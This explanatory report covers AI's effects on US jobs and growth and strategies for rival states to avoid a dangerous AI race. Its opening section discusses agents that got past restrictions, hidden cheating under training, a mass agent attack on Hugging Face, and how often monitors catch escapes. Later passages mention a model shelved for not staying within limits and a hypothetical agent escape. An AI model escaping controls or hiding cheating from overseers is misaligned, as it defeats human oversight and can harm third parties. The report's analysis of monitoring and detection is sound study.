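| Training that penalises cheating | Visible cheating falls and hidden cheating rises | Both fall |

The incident of 20 September slightly supports Christiano on the first row, because OpenAI had already strengthened its controls after July and an agent still got past its restrictions. It supports him less on the second and third rows, because an agent that breaks out to ask another chatbot a question is probably just looking for a better answer.

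If no serious incidents were detected in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether none had happened or monitors had missed them. OpenAI took a week to trace an attack in which hundreds of agents had left tens of thousands of messages behind, and agents that were trying to hide would leave fewer. A year without detected incidents would be strong evidence for the ordinary reading if monitors would catch nine in ten serious attempts, but hardly any evidence if they would catch one in ten. Companies could estimate the detection rate by having outside testers stage escapes without warning the monitoring team, and publish how many the team caught.

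## What has happened so far to jobs, wages and growth

AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. Unemployment in the United States was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026. But employers are hiring slowly, prices have mostly risen faster than pay, and young people are finding fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### The latest American figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. The monthly figure comes from a survey and can easily be wrong by 100,000 in either direction. The payroll company ADP estimated that private employers added 76,000 jobs that month, according to The Business Times' *US companies added 76,000 jobs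 in November* (2026).

If AI had caused the fall in jobs, the losses should have been largest in industries that do a lot of office work, such as finance. The government found little or no change in any major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) instead suggests that high interest rates and inflation were the reason.

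Before the November report, US employers seemed to have added 861,000 jobs from January to October, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). After the revisions and November's loss, the total was 777,000, or about 71,000 a month, less than half the average for 2023 and 2024. But the US needs fewer new jobs than it did, because many people are retiring and the government has restricted immigration. Some economists think unemployment could now stay steady with almost no job growth.

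AI is also creating jobs in building data centres and making equipment for them. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Many of these jobs will last only as long as the building boom, because running a data centre takes far fewer workers than building one. Until then, they could mask a fall in office jobs in the national total.

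Profits rose sharply in 2026 while pay mostly failed to keep up with inflation. This is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because it also happens when companies raise prices faster than wages.

### A 19 per cent gap among young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP's payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

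They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for all occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

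Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. The 19 per cent figure is therefore not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs.

Much of the gap could therefore come from young people taking different jobs. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a sales assistant, she widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. She may earn less and be disappointed, but she has a job. Young workers still did worse than older ones, since employment grew in every older age group in the sample.

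The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

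Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn from years of practice. AI can supply the rules a new accountant knows, but a senior accountant also knows which clients tend to forget their invoices.

### Was it AI or remote work?

The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

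The two explanations are hard to separate because many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate them by adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation. The difference in job growth between the most and least exposed groups shrank only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

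Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from differences in the data. It may also matter that Lambert and Schindler identified junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified them by age.

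Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, halving the 18-point difference to 9 points. This may be because something other than AI, such as the pandemic's effect on schooling, has made graduates harder to employ. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's real effect.

The timing doesn't fully support either side. Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed, and have since fallen back by 30. The end of the boom can explain 13 points of that fall but not the other 17. But AI can hardly have done much damage before many companies used it, and Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that only 3.7 per cent of firms said in September 2023 that they used it. In February 2026 the Stanford researchers accepted that AI's effects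 might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

The 19 per cent figure may also be too high for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration.

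This may be partly because the payroll sample contains few very small firms. In ADP's wider figures, firms with fewer than 20 employees accounted for more than half of the country's job gains over the past year. Some young people whom large firms didn't hire may be working at small ones.

### Why other methods find less

National averages can hide changes in small groups. According to the magazine Money, a study by Yale's Budget Lab found that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations was changing about as fast as it had after earlier technologies arrived. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change such an average.

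The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young people with and without degrees. Unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years, although those without degrees are much less likely to do jobs that AI affects. This is a good reason to think AI isn't the main cause of young people's difficulties, but it could still have added to them in a few occupations.

Other researchers compare workers who use AI with those who don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this with Danish records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Their data come only from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and the method can miss the problem that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, because a graduate whom nobody hired isn't in either group.

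### From more code to more useful software

If AI makes workers more productive, companies should eventually produce more. Programming is the best place to look for this effect, since programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues reported that developers at one firm had doubled their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that coworkers check before accepting.

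Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. There was no matching rise in downloads.

An example shows how most of the gain could disappear before a release. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work of producing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking it and dealing with users. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

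0.64 + (0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 0.77

of the time it took before. The same people can then release about 30 per cent more programs. Even if the writing took no time at all, they could release only 56 per cent more, because they would still have to do everything else.

If AI also learnt to check code and talk to users, the bottleneck would move and releases might rise much faster. Downloads wouldn't necessarily follow, because somebody who already has a good calendar app doesn't need three more. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since they exclude programs that companies write for their own use and don't reflect whether an app has improved.

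In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The figure for 2023 was 3.7 per cent, but it came from a narrower question. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent.

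The profit figure could mean that AI isn't yet saving companies much, or that they need time to reorganise, as factories did with electric motors. It could also mean that customers are getting the benefit. If AI halves every accounting firm's costs and the firms cut their prices to compete, they may make no more profit than before.

### Why forecasts of growth are so far apart

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published a very low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 per cent of those, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at about 14 per cent. The gain in productivity over the whole decade is then

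4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%,

or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but his data covered only AI from 2023 and earlier. Later in 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with figures from other studies. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, ten times Acemoglu's. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that the models then available could add 1.8 points a year to American labour productivity growth if companies adopted them widely within a decade. Anthropic sells those models, and its estimate didn't fully count the time people spend checking the models' work.

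Some economists and AI researchers think growth could be far faster. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it about every two and a half years. He thought advanced AI might cause this within the century. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found the idea plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but they thought nobody should be highly confident of it.

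They argue that if AI ended the scarcity of labour, a company could spend its income on more AI workers, which would produce more income to spend on still more.

A simple calculation shows how much output depends on the share of tasks that machines take over. People move to the tasks that remain, as in the earlier example of tasks A and B, but this time the machines are free. Automating half the tasks then doubles output.

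| Share of tasks automated over ten years | Output at the end, compared with the start | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 times | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% |
| 93% | 14 times | 30% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | Depends on chips, energy and materials |

Acemoglu's result is lower than the top row because he assumed that AI makes tasks about 14 per cent cheaper rather than free. Even if AI did every task, his formula would give a gain of only about 14 per cent over ten years at that saving. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to do nearly every task far more cheaply than people.

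The table's assumptions favour AI, since retraining takes time and machines cost money. But the table still helps explain the disagreement over explosive growth, which is mostly about what AI will be able to do. Someone who expects AI to do half of all tasks can reasonably reject explosive growth, while someone who expects it to do all of them can reasonably take the prospect seriously.

### What would show that the larger claim is coming true

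Stable employment and wages in 2026 can't disprove the claim that wages will collapse once AI can do every task, because AI can't do that yet. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can even rise before they collapse. If believers and sceptics both expected low unemployment in 2026, seeing it doesn't help us choose between their views.

Shorter-term predictions can be checked against the figures. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. This did not happen within one year, and unemployment would have to rise by at least six points for it to happen by 2030.

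People who expect most workers to lose their livelihoods should also be able to say what they would expect to see first. Several changes would support them:

- **Pay falls in occupations that AI can do completely.** It should fall towards what the software costs to run. So far, exposed occupations have lost young recruits without much difference in base pay.
- **Experienced workers lose their jobs.** This would suggest that AI had learnt what people learn from practice, and that employers were no longer just hiring fewer beginners.
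- **Displaced workers can't find other jobs.** Unemployment would rise among office workers and stay high even when the rest of the economy was growing.
- **Labour's share of national income keeps falling.** One year of high profits and weak pay isn't enough, because inflation or a recession can produce the same result.
- **Output grows much faster while people work no more hours.** Several years of productivity growth at 5 per cent or more would be far outside the recent American experience.

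Some of these signs would be worse for workers than others. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can fall almost to zero while each worker earns as much as before. It would be more worrying if pay fell in the automated occupations and then in the jobs those workers moved to, because they would be running out of other work to move into.

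## Whether rival states could avoid a dangerous race

A government that fears superintelligence may keep building it because it expects a rival to continue either way. The four main proposals for escaping this position rest on different assumptions.

| Proposal | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance | States can spot a bid in time, agree on what counts as one, stop it for long enough to matter, and avoid a war |
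| Win the race with allies | Democracies can stay ahead, and can control what they build |
| Ban superintelligence, or slow down | Rivals can check that everyone is keeping to the deal |
| Keep every option open | The right choice will become clear while there is still time to make it |

### Threatening to wreck each other's projects

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state bids for AI dominance, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position and only have to recognise it. They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

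The sabotage would start quietly, with spies reading an AI company's internal messages. An insider or a hacker might then corrupt the training data, so that the finished model was disappointing and nobody knew why. Such tampering is hard to detect because training runs often go wrong anyway. If covert sabotage failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

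A state could try to protect a data centre by burying it, but construction might take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the building work. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to bury data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

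The comparison with nuclear weapons has an obvious weakness, because a country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one that bids for AI dominance may lose only the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were among the first to examine this weakness. Suppose the project costs $500 billion and the government thinks dominance would be worth $10 trillion. On those figures, the government should go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping the project. Rivals can strengthen the deterrent by threatening wider attacks, but that makes a war more likely.

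Detecting a project in time is also hard. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, and a state took a month to decide how to respond to a spy's report, the project would make ten months' worth of progress at today's speed in that month. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, raised this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and argued that states would have to act on earlier warning signs.

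But earlier signs are vaguer, which makes it harder to agree on a line. Everybody can tell whether a nuclear bomb has destroyed a city. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from 26 per cent to 40, then 60, then 80, a rival state might not think any single rise was worth a confrontation with a nuclear power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines. It can, because a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. But it may also cross the line without realising and then treat the response as an unprovoked attack.

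Sabotage might not do lasting damage either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their model, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. A company can keep copies of its model and code in several places, and its researchers remember what they learnt. If each successful attack set a project back by three months, a rival would need four successes a year to stop it advancing. Destroying the chips would delay a project more, because they take much longer to replace, but a rival could hardly destroy a whole data centre in secret.

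The risk of escalation remains, because an American president would be unlikely to see a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas as a limited technical measure. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM on RAND's Substack, points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory and finds that two rivals who each act in their own interest do end up sabotaging each other, as MAIM predicts, but that striking first makes the situation less stable. When Root adds dangers that both sides share to the model, such as misaligned AI, the rivals gain a reason to cooperate.

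MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what frightened states would do than as a way to keep them safe. It works best as covert sabotage that buys a few months, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes building something similar on purpose. To delay superintelligence until 2040, states would make AI research public and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. Public research would make cheating easier to spot, which is difficult under MAIM, but the two governments would have to reach a deal first.

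### Winning with allies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would use its control over advanced chips to get a lead in powerful AI. It would gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. According to Semafor, he still thought in January 2026 that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

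The case for a coalition of democracies keeping the lead is strong if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway. Voters and courts can restrain an elected government, at least for now, while a dictator with AI surveillance might never lose power. A lead also allows time for safety, since a coalition eight months ahead can spend half a year testing a model and still be first, which it couldn't do with a lead of only a week. The democracies have a means of staying ahead, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

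Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, makes a more cautious case for an American lead. He thinks superintelligence would transform geopolitics but is far from certain to arrive. He wants the government to work closely with AI companies because they have most of the skill to build new models and know the most about the models' weaknesses.

Critics question what a lead in AI would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He finds it unclear how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, China would respond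 with sabotage.

Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's essay. He argued that both sides would lose a race to build AI that nobody can control as soon as either one finished, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest. Both could then benefit from "tool AI", useful systems that stay under human control, without building AGI.

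The strength of this reply depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose a government rates losing control at 100 on a scale of harm, a rival's dominance at 50, and its own victory at 0. If it races, it has an even chance of winning. If it stops alone, the rival wins.

If the chance of losing control is 90 per cent, as Tegmark estimates, the expected harm is 90 + (0.1 × 25) = 92.5 from racing and 90 + (0.1 × 50) = 95 from stopping alone. Racing is still slightly better, although both are terrible. But if the rival, with no one to race against, took a little more care and the risk fell to 85 per cent, stopping would be just as good. An agreement that neither side will build superintelligence would avoid almost all of the harm.

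If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, the expected harm is 40 from racing and 60 from stopping alone. The government should not stop alone, because the harm would still be 50 even if stopping removed that risk entirely. So people can reasonably want to win the race if they think superintelligence would probably obey its makers. If they think it wouldn't, they should care much more about getting an agreement than about who is ahead.

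### A ban, or a slower pace

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

These conditions put the burden of proof on the builders, as medical regulators do with drug companies. But the statement is only about 30 words long and doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or what to do about a country that ignores the ban. Scientific consensus could also take a very long time. Two distinguished researchers, Paul Christiano and Yann LeCun, disagree about whether today's methods could produce a superintelligence.

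Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a voluntary moratorium. It would begin when a model showed some dangerous ability, such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Each side would suspect the other of developing such models in secret and, with no way to check, would probably keep developing them too.

In September 2026 Amodei asked for something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models so that safety work could keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. Two things had persuaded him: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the three steps he proposed:

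1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators continuous access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states where they can, while recognising how hard it is to verify that those states comply.

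Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice a problem that a company would rather not report. But evaluators only observe, so this step won't slow anyone down until someone has the power to act on their findings.

Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Holding them back would protect people from a dangerous product but would not prevent recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

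Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on developers' choices and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of dice. Those choices include how carefully they train and test a model, and whether they hold it back, willingly or because they are required to, when something looks wrong. A requirement matters because a company that holds a model back voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't.

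Chinese commentators saw the September plan as a way to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to preserve American dominance. This was predictable, since Amodei has argued for keeping advanced chips from China and his plan brings China in last. His company also benefits if everybody slows down while it is among the leaders. These points help explain why a rival might refuse to slow down, though they don't show that slowing down is a bad idea.

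### Checking that the other side has slowed down

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that each prefer mutual restraint but can't directly see whether the other is cheating. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

In the model, a state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that it is keeping its word. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only a good chance of detection deters a state whose only aim is to reach AGI first.

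Detection also stops deterring cheating as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish it. Suppose cheating brings a one-off gain of 10, and a rival that notices can impose penalties of 5 a year until AGI arrives. If the rival has an even chance of noticing, the expected penalty is 2.5 a year, so a state gains by cheating once AGI is less than four years away. Inspections that catch nine cheats in ten cut that threshold to about 2.2 years. Even perfect inspections would not deter cheating in the last two years.

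RAND recommends that states agree well in advance on penalties that would still matter after AGI arrives. For example, a state that cheated might lose its share of the benefits. But a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage by cheating could ignore the penalty, so this works only if reaching AGI first doesn't give a state that kind of advantage.

Inspectors could at least count chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report roughly where they are and stop working without regular authorisation. They also suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it broke the rules, so that no foreign inspector learnt any secrets. They admit this is speculative. Such inspections would also help MAIM, because a state that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects needs to know which ones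 they are.

Counting chips gets less useful as software improves. If software efficiency triples each year, a training run can match one nine times its size from two years earlier. A treaty that limited the size of training runs would then have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep models from improving.

### Keeping every option open

In *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (September 2026), RAND researchers proposed a different kind of answer, which they call "Freedom of Action" (Jack Clark of Anthropic, *Import AI 473*, 2026). Because nobody knows how AI will develop, they want the United States to spend money now so that it can still choose later.

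They describe seven strategies it might eventually need. These include dominating AI alone, developing it jointly with China, and negotiating a verified global halt. RAND's version of deterrence goes further than MAIM: the United States would stop its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign projects. The most desperate strategy is to build self-sustaining settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. The choice between the seven depends on five questions:

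- **How close is the danger?** If it is close, measures that buy time and build defences look better. If it is distant, the case for going faster is stronger.
- **Can people and advanced AI live together stably?** If they can't, governments should restrain AI or find some other way to protect people.
- **Can states cooperate on restraint?** If they can't, only coercion is left.
- **Can one state get a decisive lead?** If it can, and the United States expects to keep that lead, acting alone may be sensible.
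- **Can governments suppress AI projects?** If they can't, others can press ahead however carefully the United States behaves.

For now, the strategy calls for research on AI safety, technology for verifying agreements, better information about computing power at home and abroad, and emergency plans. Much of this would be useful whatever the answers turn out to be, and it takes time. If verification technology takes three years to develop, a government that starts work only when it wants a treaty will have to wait three years for the technology.

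But the options can interfere with one another. A country that builds enormous data centres to keep the option of dominating will find it harder to persuade China that it wants restraint. If AI improves quickly, an option can also disappear before anyone knows whether it was needed. Freedom of Action offers a sensible plan for the next few years' budget, but it doesn't specify when a president should choose between the options.

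Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make the narrower recommendation that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than try to win it or slow it down. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller warns against assuming that the first country past some AGI threshold will inevitably dominate the world, because this assumption draws attention away from keeping the race stable.

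### The administration's case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has made the argument more carefully. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks coming second would increase both known and unknown dangers, particularly from adversaries, and being first would make them easier to deal with. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the administration also thinks too much regulation would make the country less competitive with China.

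The AI developers who found weaknesses in today's encryption were in the United States rather than China, which gives this argument some support. Nobody can yet verify a slowdown, so an American president who agreed to one would be relying largely on trust. A slowdown would also delay whatever medicines and growth AI might bring.

Clayton's argument is much weaker on loss of control. Being first helps a country deal with a dangerous technology only if the country can control it, and OpenAI has already shelved one model because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits. The argument also works best against one country stopping alone, which Amodei doesn't propose. Alberto thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because China is too far behind. If he is right, the administration could use part of that lead to work on safety and still be first. If the lead is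 only a few weeks, Clayton's worry is much more serious.

### Promises and laws

Most of what governments did in the autumn of 2026 doesn't bind anyone to build AI more slowly or safely. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's anger.

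Trump's executive order of the same day does bind federal agencies, but only in what they call AI. American export controls on chips have more force, because a company that breaks them can face criminal charges. The controls may slow China down, but they don't commit either country to restraint.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. The report is due around 1 February 2027, though Hindustan Times says the work could go on longer. Officials expect the task force to leave most risk management to the industry. It will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest better responses under existing government powers. It can't make laws, but its recommendations could take effect quickly because its members include the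 vice president and the defence secretary.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build, but the channel could prevent the kind of mistake that makes MAIM so dangerous. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an act of war. A quick, believable explanation could stop it from retaliating.

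Congress could turn some of the companies' promises into law. A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill that the old one hasn't passed by then lapses. The new Congress could require independent evaluators at every leading company, make companies report serious incidents, and create a register of large computing sites. Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

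RAND recommends registers, audits and incident reporting as part of national security, because they would let the United States prove that it was keeping to an agreement. These measures wouldn't oblige it to make an agreement, so a legislator who wants to beat China could vote for them alongside one who wants to stop the race, provided the United States could follow the rules without losing much of its lead.
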